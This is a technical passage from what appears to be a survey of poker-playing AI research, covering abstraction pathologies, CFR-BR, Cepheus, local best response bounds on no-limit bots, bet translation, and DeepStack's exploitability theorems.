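In the full game, the row player's best strategy is to play B eight times out of nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. If an abstraction leaves the row player only B and the column player only c, its solution is to play B every time. In the full game, that strategy guarantees only 5, so its exploitability is 0.33.

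Suppose a refinement gives the row player A as well. Against an opponent who can only play c, A wins 8 and B wins 5, so the solver now always plays A. In the full game, the column player answers with d, the row player gets nothing, and the exploitability is 5.33. The extra option hurts the row player because the solver uses it to exploit a limitation that the real opponent does not have.

Giving the opponent more options in the abstract game can also produce a strategy that guarantees less in the full game. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that plays B at least five-eighths of the time is an equilibrium strategy for the row player, and all of these guarantee at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c leaves a single equilibrium, in which the row player plays B six-elevenths of the time and is guaranteed only 3.27 in the full game.

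Waugh and colleagues proved that refining the tested player's abstraction never increases exploitability if the opponent is not abstracted. The solver then finds the available strategy with the best worst case in the real game, and a finer abstraction only adds strategies to choose from. The last three rows of the Leduc table show this. However, Waugh and colleagues considered the approach infeasible for large poker games because the solver would need to represent the opponent's full strategy.

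### Larger abstractions in limit hold'em

Waugh and colleagues expected the pathologies to be common in Texas hold'em because they had come up so easily in a small game. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues checked this with their exact best-response calculation, and the results were more encouraging. When they split each group in two in abstractions with five and six groups per round, exploitability fell slightly in both cases. They also tried four ways of grouping hands, and with each one, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, though with diminishing returns.

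These experiments included only two strict refinements, so they show that pathologies are not the usual result in limit hold'em but cannot rule them out. Johanson and colleagues also plotted the University of Alberta's own programs from 2007 to 2010, whose exploitability fell steadily from 298 to 135 mbb/g. But the plot leaves out the group's 2009 competition entry, which Bowling and colleagues later put at 441 mbb/g, the worst of the series. Its designers had used strategy grafting, which solves the abstraction in separate fragments. This allowed a much finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about exploitability.

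### Altered payoffs and overfitting

Two other findings from 2011 suggested that an exact equilibrium of the abstract game was the wrong target.

Polaris's designers altered the payoffs for four of its strategies, for example by adding 7% to every win, in the hope of winning more from weak opponents. They expected this to make the strategies more exploitable. But when Johanson and colleagues measured the strategies in the unaltered game, each was slightly less exploitable than the ordinary equilibrium of the same abstraction.

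They followed this up in a smaller abstraction, varying the winner's bonus from −25% to 25%. The unaltered equilibrium had an exploitability of 267.2 mbb/g. A 4% bonus reduced this to 261.2, and a 7% bonus to 261.4. The improvement is only about 2%, but any change to the payoffs should have made the strategy worse in the game that CFR was meant to solve. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors caused by abstraction, though they did not test this explanation.

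Johanson and colleagues also found that running the solver too long made its strategies more exploitable in the full game. They saved strategies at intervals during a CFR run and measured each one. Exploitability in the full game dropped quickly at first and then rose slowly, even though exploitability in the abstract game kept falling.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports real exploitability for two abstractions, each with 57 million information sets. The first had ten groups of hands per round, and its exploitability reached a low of 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes, then rose to 305. The second had 9,000 groups per round, and players forgot which groups their hands were in earlier. Its exploitability fell to 241 mbb/g within the first hour, then rose to 289.

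This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The row-and-column game suggests a likely reason, which is that the longer the solver runs, the more precisely it fits the strategy to an opponent limited by the abstraction.

### Training against an unabstracted opponent

The proof by Waugh and colleagues suggested a solution, which was to abstract the agent but not its opponent. With ordinary CFR, the opponent's half of the computation would have needed 140 terabytes of memory. Johanson and colleagues avoided this requirement in 2012 with CFR-BR, a method in which the opponent plays a best response for most of the game.

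CFR's guarantee requires only that each player's average regret shrink towards zero. A player who always uses a best response has nothing to regret, so it can take the place of a second CFR player. Computing a complete best response in every iteration would have been far too slow, however, at 76 processor-days each time. Each iteration of CFR-BR therefore covers only part of the game:

- The program deals a random flop and turn.
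- For everything that can happen from the turn onwards, it computes an exact best response to the agent's current strategy, using real cards instead of groups.
- It updates the agent's regrets against this response and then discards the response.
- In the first two rounds, where a best response would depend on every possible later card, the opponent uses an ordinary unabstracted CFR strategy.

This reduces the memory needed for the opponent to about one gigabyte. With high probability, the agent's average strategy approaches the least exploitable strategy that its abstraction can express.

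Johanson and colleagues first tried CFR-BR on a two-round version of hold'em, which was small enough to solve using ordinary CFR with an unabstracted opponent. With a five-group abstraction, CFR ended at an exploitability of 144 mbb/g when both players were abstracted and 81 mbb/g when the opponent was not. CFR-BR also reached 81 mbb/g.

They then applied it to full limit hold'em. The table gives real exploitability in mbb/g.

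| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups per round | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Used by Hyperborean in 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

In the ten-group abstraction, more than two-thirds of the exploitability came from the choice of strategy, not the coarseness of the groups. CFR-BR also did better with 57 million information sets than CFR did with a hundred times as many. Even with two groups per round, an abstraction small enough for its strategy to fit on a floppy disk, it had an exploitability of 218 mbb/g, lower than any of Polaris's five strategies.

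Despite this improvement, the CFR-BR strategies lost between 17 and 26 mbb/g against CFR strategies from the same abstractions. They give up some profit against opponents limited by the same abstraction to protect themselves against opponents that aren't. A designer who wanted to win the annual competition might reasonably have preferred plain CFR.

For a while, CFR-BR looked like a possible route to solving the game. Johanson reports that further computation with the 2011 abstraction lowered exploitability to 37 mbb/g. Later in 2012, his group tried a much larger abstraction that grouped hands only in the final round, into about two million groups. It used about two terabytes of memory and reached 26.6 mbb/g. The target was 1 mbb/g, and the result convinced the group that their abstraction technique would not reach it at any size they could handle.

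### Cepheus

Cepheus, the program that reached the target, used no abstraction except to treat deals that differ only by a relabeling of suits as the same. That left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times more than in any previously solved game of hidden information.

In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) describe how they solved the game. Ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes to store its regrets and strategy. They rounded the numbers, compressed them to 10.9 terabytes and spread them over the disks of 200 computers. They also used CFR+, a faster variant that resets a regret to zero whenever it becomes negative. The program can then return to an action as soon as it proves useful, whereas in ordinary CFR later gains must first cancel the negative regret built up over a long run of bad results. The computation ran for 68.5 days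 on 4,800 processors.

The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved if someone has found a strategy that secures at least the game value from the starting position in either seat. They added "essentially" because Cepheus falls short of this by an amount too small to detect in a human lifetime of play.

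They made this precise by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always uses a perfect counter-strategy. That comes to about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the threshold is

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or about 1 mbb/g

The factor of 1.64 corresponds to 95% confidence. Against a strategy with an exploitability of 1 mbb/g, even this opponent would have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind at the end.

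The threshold depends on the amount of luck in ordinary play. With the paired deals from the Polaris matches, which had a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb/g per pair, two such players could detect an edge of about 0.4 mbb/g over their lifetimes. Cepheus would not quite meet that stricter threshold.

Bowling and colleagues used the accelerated method from 2011 to compute an exact best response to Cepheus in each seat, so the exploitability figure does not depend on any sample of hands. They had checked their implementation on small games and against independent calculations for simple limit hold'em strategies.

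This check mattered because theory did not guarantee the result. The convergence proofs for CFR and CFR+ apply to the average strategy over all iterations, but Cepheus uses the strategy from the last iteration, which was less exploitable. The rounding could also have introduced errors. Computing a best response to the finished strategy accounts for both, however the strategy was produced.

Bowling and colleagues later played Cepheus against earlier programs from Alberta. Each match used a million deals, each played twice, with the seats reversed the second time. All figures are in mbb/g.

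| Agent | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

(The 2012 paper gives 104 for Hyperborean 2011.)

As in the 2010 competition, the match results give only weak lower bounds on exploitability. Against each Hyperborean program, Cepheus won less than a tenth of what a best response would have won. The 2009 version lost slightly less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did, although it was 174 mbb/g more exploitable.

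## No-limit poker bots of 2013 to 2016 and local best response

In 2013, when researchers were close to solving limit hold'em, Johanson described the situation in no-limit as bleak. The competition's no-limit games were too large for anyone to compute a best response. He proposed a smaller no-limit game in which researchers could measure exploitability exactly and compare methods of abstraction, but the exploitability of the competition bots would still have been unknown.

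Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced local best response (LBR) in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* as a way to get a lower bound on a bot's exploitability with little computation. LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against the tested agent. At each decision, it calculates how likely the agent is to hold each possible hand, then picks the action that would win the most if neither player bet again. A true best response would plan further ahead, so LBR's winnings can fall well short of the agent's exploitability. Against the leading no-limit bots of the time, LBR won more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

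### How LBR chooses an action

LBR can look up the tested agent's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each private hand at any point in the game, but not the hand the agent holds. It therefore tracks the agent's range, which is the probability of each hand the agent might hold, given the play so far. At the start, the range gives equal probability to each of the 1,225 pairs that can be formed from the 50 cards LBR does not hold. When a public card appears, LBR removes the hands that contain it.

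Each action by the agent changes the range according to Bayes' rule. If the agent takes action a, then for every hand h

new probability of h = old probability of h × P(a with h) / P(a)

where P(a with h) is the agent's probability of taking that action when it holds h, and P(a) is the average of this probability over the old range. Suppose 30% of the range consists of strong hands, and the agent bets with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After a bet, the strong hands have a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the weak hands 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the agent now has a strong hand with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. If it checks instead, the probability drops to about 10%.

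LBR next computes w, its chance of winning the showdown if both players check or call until the end. It compares its own hand with each hand in the range for every possible deal of the remaining public cards, and counts a tie as half a win. Schmid notes that a program can compute this exactly and efficiently in hold'em.

LBR then puts a value on each action. It ignores the chips it has already put in the pot, since it cannot take them back, so folding is worth 0. Let "pot" be the chips now in the pot, "owed" the amount LBR must add to call, and s the size of a bet or raise on top of that. Then

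value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × owed

value of betting s = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + s) − (1 − w′) × (owed + s)]

Here f is the probability that the agent folds to the bet. LBR finds it by looking up the agent's reply with every hand in the range. The term w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. It is usually lower than w, because the agent tends to fold its weaker hands. LBR repeats the calculation for each bet size it may use and takes the action with the highest value.

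For example, suppose the pot is 2 big blinds and LBR owes nothing. It wins 50% of showdowns against the agent's whole range, but only 35% against the hands that do not fold to a bet of 2. Checking counts as a call with nothing owed, so it is worth

0.50 × 2 = 1.00

If the agent folds 40% of the time, a bet of 2 is worth

0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × (0.35 × 4 − 0.65 × 2) = 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86

If the agent folds 60% of the time, the same bet is worth

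0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × (0.35 × 4 − 0.65 × 2) = 1.20 + 0.04 = 1.24

LBR therefore checks against the agent that folds 40% of the time and bets against the one that folds 60%. With the other numbers unchanged, it would switch from checking to betting at a fold rate of about 47%. Almost all of the bet's value comes from folds, since LBR's expected gain when the agent calls is only 0.1 big blinds.

These values ignore possibilities such as the agent raising where LBR assumes a call, or either player betting again later. But they only guide LBR's choices, and the bound comes from the chips LBR actually wins in the two seats.

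LBR takes little computation because it needs the agent's strategy only at the points that come up in play and directly after the bets it considers. Lisý and Bowling ran it in batches of 1,000 hands. A batch took less than half an hour if LBR could only fold or call, and up to about eight hours if it considered 56 bet sizes. LBR can also test a bot that computes its strategy during play, if the bot can output its action probabilities for every hand it might hold within a few minutes.

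### Agents that always call or always fold

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on some very simple agents, including one that always calls. In the competition's game, with stacks of 200 big blinds, it is easy to work out a best response to this agent. The responder waits until all five public cards are on the table, then goes all-in if it is more likely than not to win. It does so on half of its hands, and it wins three-quarters of those and loses the rest, for an average of

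½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

or 50,000 mbb/g.

When LBR chose its actions in all four rounds, it won 33 big blinds per hand. It goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, which often happens before the flop, and it loses its whole stack if the later cards are bad for it. A best response would have waited to see those cards before betting. When Lisý and Bowling made LBR check and call in the first two rounds, it won almost the full 50 big blinds per hand. When it chose its actions only in the last round, it won all 50.

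LBR's winnings can depend on which bets it is allowed to make. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a later no-limit program, reports results against an agent that folds to every bet and checks when it faces none. An LBR limited to folding and calling won only 250 mbb/g, because the agent gave up its small blind as dealer but could check to a showdown in the other seat. Once LBR could bet, it won the full 750 mbb/g.

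### Results against four competition bots

The main experiment covered four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two were the University of Alberta's Hyperborean entries from 2013 and 2014. The other two, by independent programmers, were Eric Jackson's Slumbot and Tim Reiff's Act1, which came second and third in 2016. Each played a strategy computed with CFR in an abstraction of the game.

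Lisý and Bowling had also asked the developers of Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 winner, but they could not support the test before the paper's deadline. The bot used purification to fit the competition's disk limit, meaning it always took the most probable action instead of randomising. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make it highly exploitable.

LBR played 50,000 deals against each bot in each setting, playing every deal twice, the second time with the seats reversed. The table gives its winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. In the rounds where LBR did not choose its actions, it always checked or called.

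| Bets LBR could make | Rounds in which it chose | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All four | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| None (fold or call only) | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
| Pot-sized and all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
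| Sizes in the bot's own abstraction | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 sizes | All four | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

The 56 bet sizes are an all-in bet and 55 multiples of the pot. The multiples start at 5% of the pot, and each is 15% larger than the one before, so the largest is about 95 times the pot.

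Each row is a different legal strategy for LBR, so the highest figure in each column is the best bound for that bot. The lowest of these is the 3,302 mbb/g for Act1. Even at the bottom of its confidence interval, it is 3,180 mbb/g, so with 97.5% confidence every bot's exploitability is above that figure. Folding every hand costs 750, less than a quarter as much. (Picking the highest of several noisy results biases a bound upwards, but for Act1 the next-highest is about 700 lower, so the bias must be very small.)

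Even when it never bet, LBR won at least 390 mbb/g from every bot, about eight times the margin that a strong professional aims for. It used the information it had about the bot's range to decide when to call and when to fold.

The competition results gave no sign of losses on this scale. The top bots of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/g of one another, margins small enough for a technical fault to matter. Waugh (2016) explained in *ACPC 2016* that the extra matches meant to separate the top four had all used the same sequence of cards, so the organisers had to play new matches and correct the ranking. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 by a statistically significant margin in the corrected ranking, but LBR won over 700 mbb/g more from Slumbot than from Act1.

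Act1 could still be the more exploitable of the two, because both figures are lower bounds and LBR may have missed more of Act1's weaknesses. But as in limit hold'em, close results in the competition did not indicate low exploitability.

The losses are also far larger than those in limit hold'em, where a best response won 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean's 2010 entry. One reason is that a player can lose up to 200 big blinds on a hand in the competition's no-limit game, compared with 24 in limit hold'em, so a mistake in a large pot costs far more.

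### Why LBR does better when it waits

The version of LBR that could use all 56 bet sizes in every round had the most freedom, but it won only 574 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, less than the version that never bet. It won eight times as much when it was limited to checking and calling in the first two rounds. If Lisý and Bowling had tried only the freer version, their bounds for both Hyperborean bots would have been lower than what a player loses by always folding.

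One reason they give is that LBR makes large bets before it has learned much about the agent's hand, as it did against the agent that always calls. The other is that its early bets make the agent fold while the pot is still small.

The decision above shows the second problem. If the agent folds 60% of the time, betting is worth 1.24 big blinds and checking 1.00, so LBR bets and usually takes a pot of 2. But the figure for checking assumes that nobody bets again. If LBR could expect to win another half a big blind from the agent's mistakes in later rounds, checking would be worth 1.50, yet LBR would still bet.

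Forcing LBR to check and call early avoids this. More hands reach the last two rounds, where LBR has more information about the agent's range and few or no public cards are still to come, so its assumption that betting stops does less harm. The effect was much weaker for Act1. LBR won 2,429 mbb/g from it without the restriction and 3,302 with it. Lisý and Bowling do not explain the difference.

### Unfamiliar bets and how bots translate them

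Like the limit programs, the competition bots grouped hands, but they also allowed only a few bet sizes. If the opponent bet some other amount, the bot had to treat it as one of those sizes, a step called translation. Either simplification could in principle have caused the losses to LBR.

Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) had already presented evidence against translation in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*. They studied hard translation, the usual method of the time, which always picks the closest known bet. If a bot treats bets of half the pot and one and a half times the pot as the same pot-sized bet, its opponent can bet the larger amount with good hands and the smaller amount with bad ones without the bot responding differently.

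One responder exploited the way the bot interpreted bet sizes, without using its own cards. It checked or called until the flop, then made the largest bet that the bot would treat as pot-sized. On the turn, it made the smallest bet that the bot would treat as all-in.

The game had blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $1,000. The bot judged how close two bets were by their ratio, which puts the boundary between a pot-sized and an all-in bet at the square root of their product. If both players have only called before the flop, the pot is $4 and each has $998 left, so the boundary is √(4 × 998), or about $63. The bot therefore reads a bet of $63 as a bet of $4. If it calls, the pot grows to $130, but the bot plays on as if it were $12. When it then faces a bet that it reads as all-in, the risk looks far too large for a $12 pot, and it folds too often.

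This responder won $27.01 per hand, or about 13,500 mbb/g. Schnizlein and colleagues then tried soft translation, which chooses randomly between the known sizes just above and just below the actual bet, favouring the closer one. The responder lost $5.66 per hand against it. Another responder copied the bot's own strategy but bet larger amounts with its best hands and smaller amounts with the others. It won $5.42 per hand against hard translation and still won $1.50, or 750 mbb/g, against soft translation.

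They also calculated exact exploitability in a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em, without grouping any cards, so that all the loss came from missing bet sizes. Each player anted $1. Averaged over the two seats, a bot that knew only pot-sized and all-in bets had an exploitability of $1.24 per hand with hard translation and $0.93 with soft. Adding bets of half the pot and twice the pot reduced these figures to $0.46 and $0.32. In this game, adding the bet sizes helped more than switching to soft translation.

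Later bots used more refined formulas. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, describes the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which came from exact solutions to simplified poker games. If a bet x lies between the known sizes A and B, all measured as fractions of the pot, the bot reads it as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

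For example, suppose an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest known options are a check and a bet of a quarter of the pot. Then x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, and the bot treats the bet as a check one time in six.

### Why most of the loss came from grouping cards

In one setting, Lisý and Bowling restricted LBR to the bet sizes in Hyperborean's own abstraction, so the bot never had to translate a bet. LBR still won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 version and 4,789 mbb/g from the 2014 version. Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to the grouping of cards. An unfinished CFR run could also make a bot exploitable, but they note that recent competition bots had generally converged well within their abstract games.

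Unfamiliar bet sizes added little. With all 56 sizes, LBR won about 320 mbb/g more from the 2013 version and slightly less from the 2014 version, though the latter difference was within the margin of error. Lisý and Bowling did not know exactly which sizes Slumbot and Act1 used, but such bots almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets. With only these two sizes, LBR won more from Slumbot than with all 56, and it achieved about 79% of its best result against Act1.

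Grouping cards makes a bot much easier to exploit because the bot has to play every hand in a group the same way. Suppose a bot folds to a pot-sized bet half the time on average, so that an opponent with a hopeless hand breaks even by bluffing. The grouping could hide a difference between sets of public cards, so that the bot folds 70% of the time on some and 30% on others. LBR can distinguish between these sets, so it can bluff where the bot folds 70% of the time, gaining 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the pot, and bet its strong hands where the bot folds only 30% of the time and will usually call.

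Schmid instead blames translation for the bots' exploitability. Hyperborean's LBR results do not fit this, since it lost nearly as much or more when there was nothing to translate. But they do not show that its translation was sound, because LBR looks only one action ahead. It could not plan a sequence like the one from 2009, in which an oversized bet on the flop set up another on the turn. A responder that could might have won more from unfamiliar bets.

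### A bot that distinguished every hand

Schmid's argument relies partly on another bot that Lisý and Bowling tested. It did not group cards, but it could use only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Even with so few bets, its strategy filled almost two terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute, according to Moravčík and colleagues. To make the computation feasible, its designers reduced the stacks to 100 big blinds.

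When LBR could use only the same four actions, it lost 536 mbb/g. Researchers could compute a full best response in this restricted game, and it won 90 mbb/g, 626 mbb/g more than LBR. The bot had few weaknesses within the restricted game, and LBR lost more through its own short-sighted play than it could win by exploiting them.

The result changed completely when LBR could use other bet sizes. With all 56 sizes available in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/g against the bot with hard translation. With only the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in, it still won 1,849 mbb/g. Soft translation reduced the bot's loss by less than a fifth, from 2,403 to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g.

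Either simplification alone can cause very large losses. Hyperborean lost over 4,700 mbb/g even when it did not have to translate any bets, while this bot, which did not group any cards, lost 2,403 mbb/g. The figures are not directly comparable because the second bot had only half as many chips to lose on each hand, but they show why designers could not solve the problem by moving memory from one kind of detail to the other. Lisý and Bowling concluded that poker bots would need a substantially different approach. An alternative to translation was already in development. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) found that solving the rest of the game afresh after an unfamiliar bet leaves a bot much less exploitable.

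An ordinary opponent could also exploit hard translation more easily than grouped cards. LBR exploits grouped cards by looking up the bot's complete strategy, which a human or a rival bot would not have. To exploit hard translation, an opponent only has to know which bets the bot treats alike, and Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that could estimate this accurately within 100 hands.

### Choosing the settings

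LBR's results depend heavily on which bets it may make and when, so researchers usually run it with several settings and report the highest figure. Moravčík and colleagues explain that more options can lower the bound, because LBR may take a small profit now and miss the chance to exploit a larger flaw later. They added a setting in which LBR could use 56 bet sizes on the flop but could only fold or call afterwards. With this setting, LBR won 983 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, 1,227 from Slumbot and 847 from Act1, between a fifth and a third of the best bounds for these bots.

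Gruslys and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, found the same problem in an agent trained by self-play. They tried LBR with pot-sized and all-in bets, and also with only folding and calling. To their surprise, only the version limited to folding and calling exploited their agent.

LBR is still in use. *OpenHoldem* (2020) included it in a standard set of tests for no-limit agents, and Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used it to track an agent's progress during training. LBR lost about 1,623 mbb/g to the final version. A loss like this gives no useful bound on exploitability, and a larger loss does not mean that the agent is less exploitable. The bot that distinguished every hand also beat LBR comfortably until LBR could use other bet sizes.

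Other games need a different way of valuing positions, since LBR's formulas depend on the rules of poker. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts LBR to competitive Pokémon. Its responder has access to the agent's strategy and picks the best reply each turn according to a fixed evaluation of the position. One version of the agent used a tree search that is not designed to find an equilibrium. It was an even match for a set of fixed opponents, but the local responder exploited it in every mode of play the researchers tried.

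## DeepStack and later search-based poker agents

The bots that LBR exploited all looked up their actions in a strategy computed in advance for an abstract game. DeepStack, the no-limit program that Moravčík and colleagues described in 2017, works out a new strategy for the rest of the hand each time it has to act. LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting they tried, and has also lost to later agents built on the same idea. But a losing responder gives no lower bound above zero, so the exploitability of these agents remains unknown. Researchers have therefore tried to bound exploitability from above, and have measured the exploitability of the same search methods exactly in small games.

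### Re-solving the rest of the hand

Between decisions, DeepStack keeps its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what the opponent can expect to win with that hand.

When DeepStack has to act, it uses CFR to solve the rest of the hand from the current public state. For each hand the opponent might hold, the calculation lets the opponent either play on or take the amount listed for that hand. CFR looks for a strategy against which playing on is no better than taking the listed amount. If it finds one, switching to that strategy has not made DeepStack more exploitable. DeepStack takes one action from the strategy, updates its lists and discards the rest of the strategy.

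Before the turn, too much of the hand remains for DeepStack to solve, so it looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round and gets the value of what follows from a neural network. The network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and estimates the value of every hand each player could hold. Cutting off the lookahead reduces the calculation from about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10⁷, which a single graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

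This removes the need for translation, because each calculation starts from the bet the opponent actually made. The bot from 2009 could treat a $63 bet as a $4 one and play on as if the pot were $12, whereas DeepStack would start its next calculation from the real pot of $130. DeepStack also distinguishes all its hands when it acts, so it is no longer forced to play different hands the same way. It still groups hands to estimate values further ahead, and errors from that grouping can affect its play.

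### LBR's results

LBR needs the agent's action probabilities for every hand the agent might hold, and DeepStack computes these at each decision. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the results against the bot from the previous section that distinguished every hand but had to translate unfamiliar bets. That bot played with stacks of 100 big blinds, while DeepStack played with 200.

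| Bets LBR could make | Against DeepStack | Against the bot that translated bets |
|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | −428 ± 87 | −424 ± 37 |
| Pot-sized and all-in, last two rounds | −383 ± 219 | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | −775 ± 255 | 2,403 ± 87 |
| 56 sizes, flop only | −602 ± 214 | 1,008 ± 68 |

The error margins for DeepStack are wide, but LBR loses at least 164 mbb/g even at the end of each interval most favourable to it. Moravčík and colleagues included the last setting because DeepStack depends most on its neural networks on the flop. They also varied the bets that DeepStack considers for its own next action, and LBR still lost between 383 and 479 mbb/g.

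*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, which trains its value network on situations from its own games rather than the randomly generated ones used for DeepStack. Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL against LBR only in the second setting, where LBR lost 881 mbb/g. The reported margin of ±94 is one standard deviation, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±184. The paper lists no LBR result for Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that beat four leading professionals in 2017.

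Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, presented a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard. They used only the version of LBR that folds or calls, and it lost 434 ± 9 mbb/g. For Supremus, a 2020 program that improved on DeepStack's method, they report a loss to the same version of 951 ± 96. (Their table describes all its margins as standard errors, but the ones it repeats for LBR against Slumbot and DeepStack are 95% intervals.)

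### What LBR's losses show

The fold-or-call version of LBR did almost equally badly against DeepStack, Student of Games and the bot that translated bets. But the translating bot lost 2,403 mbb/g once LBR could use more bet sizes, so the Student of Games result is little evidence of how it handles unusual bets. There is reason to expect Student of Games to do better than the translating bot, since it also searches from the real state of the game, but its designers did not report a test against an LBR that could bet. The evidence for DeepStack is stronger because it was also tested with the LBR settings that had exposed weaknesses in the older bots.

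LBR's losses show that DeepStack lacks the kind of flaw that cost those bots thousands of mbb/g. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is substantially less exploitable or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated lookahead, but LBR's results don't establish which.

The size of LBR's loss to an agent is better evidence about LBR than about the agent. A best response never loses on average over both seats, so if LBR loses 383 mbb/g to DeepStack, it falls short of a best response by at least that much. Against ReBeL, it falls short by at least 881 mbb/g. The larger loss to ReBeL does not show that ReBeL is less exploitable than DeepStack.

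LBR's shortfall from a best response could easily be larger than its loss to DeepStack. In the restricted game where researchers could compute both, a best response won 626 mbb/g more than LBR. If the gap against DeepStack were the same in the second setting, where LBR lost 383 mbb/g, a best response would win 626 − 383 = 243 mbb/g, nearly five times a professional's target. The true gap is unknown, so this only illustrates how much exploitability a losing responder can miss.

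### DeepStack's theorem

An upper bound would settle the question if it were low enough. Moravčík and colleagues proved one for continual re-solving:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here T is the number of CFR iterations in each calculation, ε is a limit on the error of the value function, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. With accurate values and enough iterations, exploitability therefore comes as close to zero as desired. The detailed version also counts the number of times d that the agent re-solves:

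exploitability ≤ (d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

The constants k and j depend on the game and on where the lookahead stops. In the proof, k is the product of the payoff range, the number of information sets in the lookahead, and the square root of the number of actions.

A rough calculation for DeepStack's first decision shows how large this becomes. Payoffs run from −200 to 200 big blinds, there are 169 strategically different starting hands, and DeepStack considers five actions over 1,000 iterations. Even if the lookahead contained only this one decision, the first term would be

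400 × 169 × √5 / √1,000 ≈ 4,800 big blinds per hand

A player can lose at most 200 big blinds in a hand, so the bound is useless. Reducing this term to 50 mbb/g would take about nine trillion iterations.

The error bound ε is also unknown. It must cover the total error over all of a player's hands in the worst situation that could arise. The designers measured only the average prediction error over sample situations, which does not limit the worst case.

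The theorem also does not apply to DeepStack as it played. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when DeepStack considers only a few bets. DeepStack also fills its list of opponent values with results from self-play, while the proof requires values from a best response. They used self-play values because these usually gave less exploitable strategies in small games, but they had no proof that the method was sound.

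*Student of Games* includes a similar theorem and points out a problem with DeepStack's definition of error. Its example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability 0.501. The second player's best reply is always tails, which makes heads worth −1 to the first player and tails worth 1. A value function that returned 0 for both would have a total error of 2 by DeepStack's measure. But those zeros are exactly right if the second player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, which lowers that player's expected payoff by only 0.002.

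Schmid and colleagues therefore accept values that come from any nearly optimal strategy. With this definition, they prove that exploitability is at most

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T))

D is the number of re-solving steps, F bounds the number of places where the search uses the value function, N the number of information sets in the search tree, U the difference in value between any two strategies, and A the number of actions. This describes the error more realistically, but the other factors are still very large in hold'em. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that more search and better value estimates lower its bound, and that the bound grows only in proportion to the number of decisions.

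### Certificates

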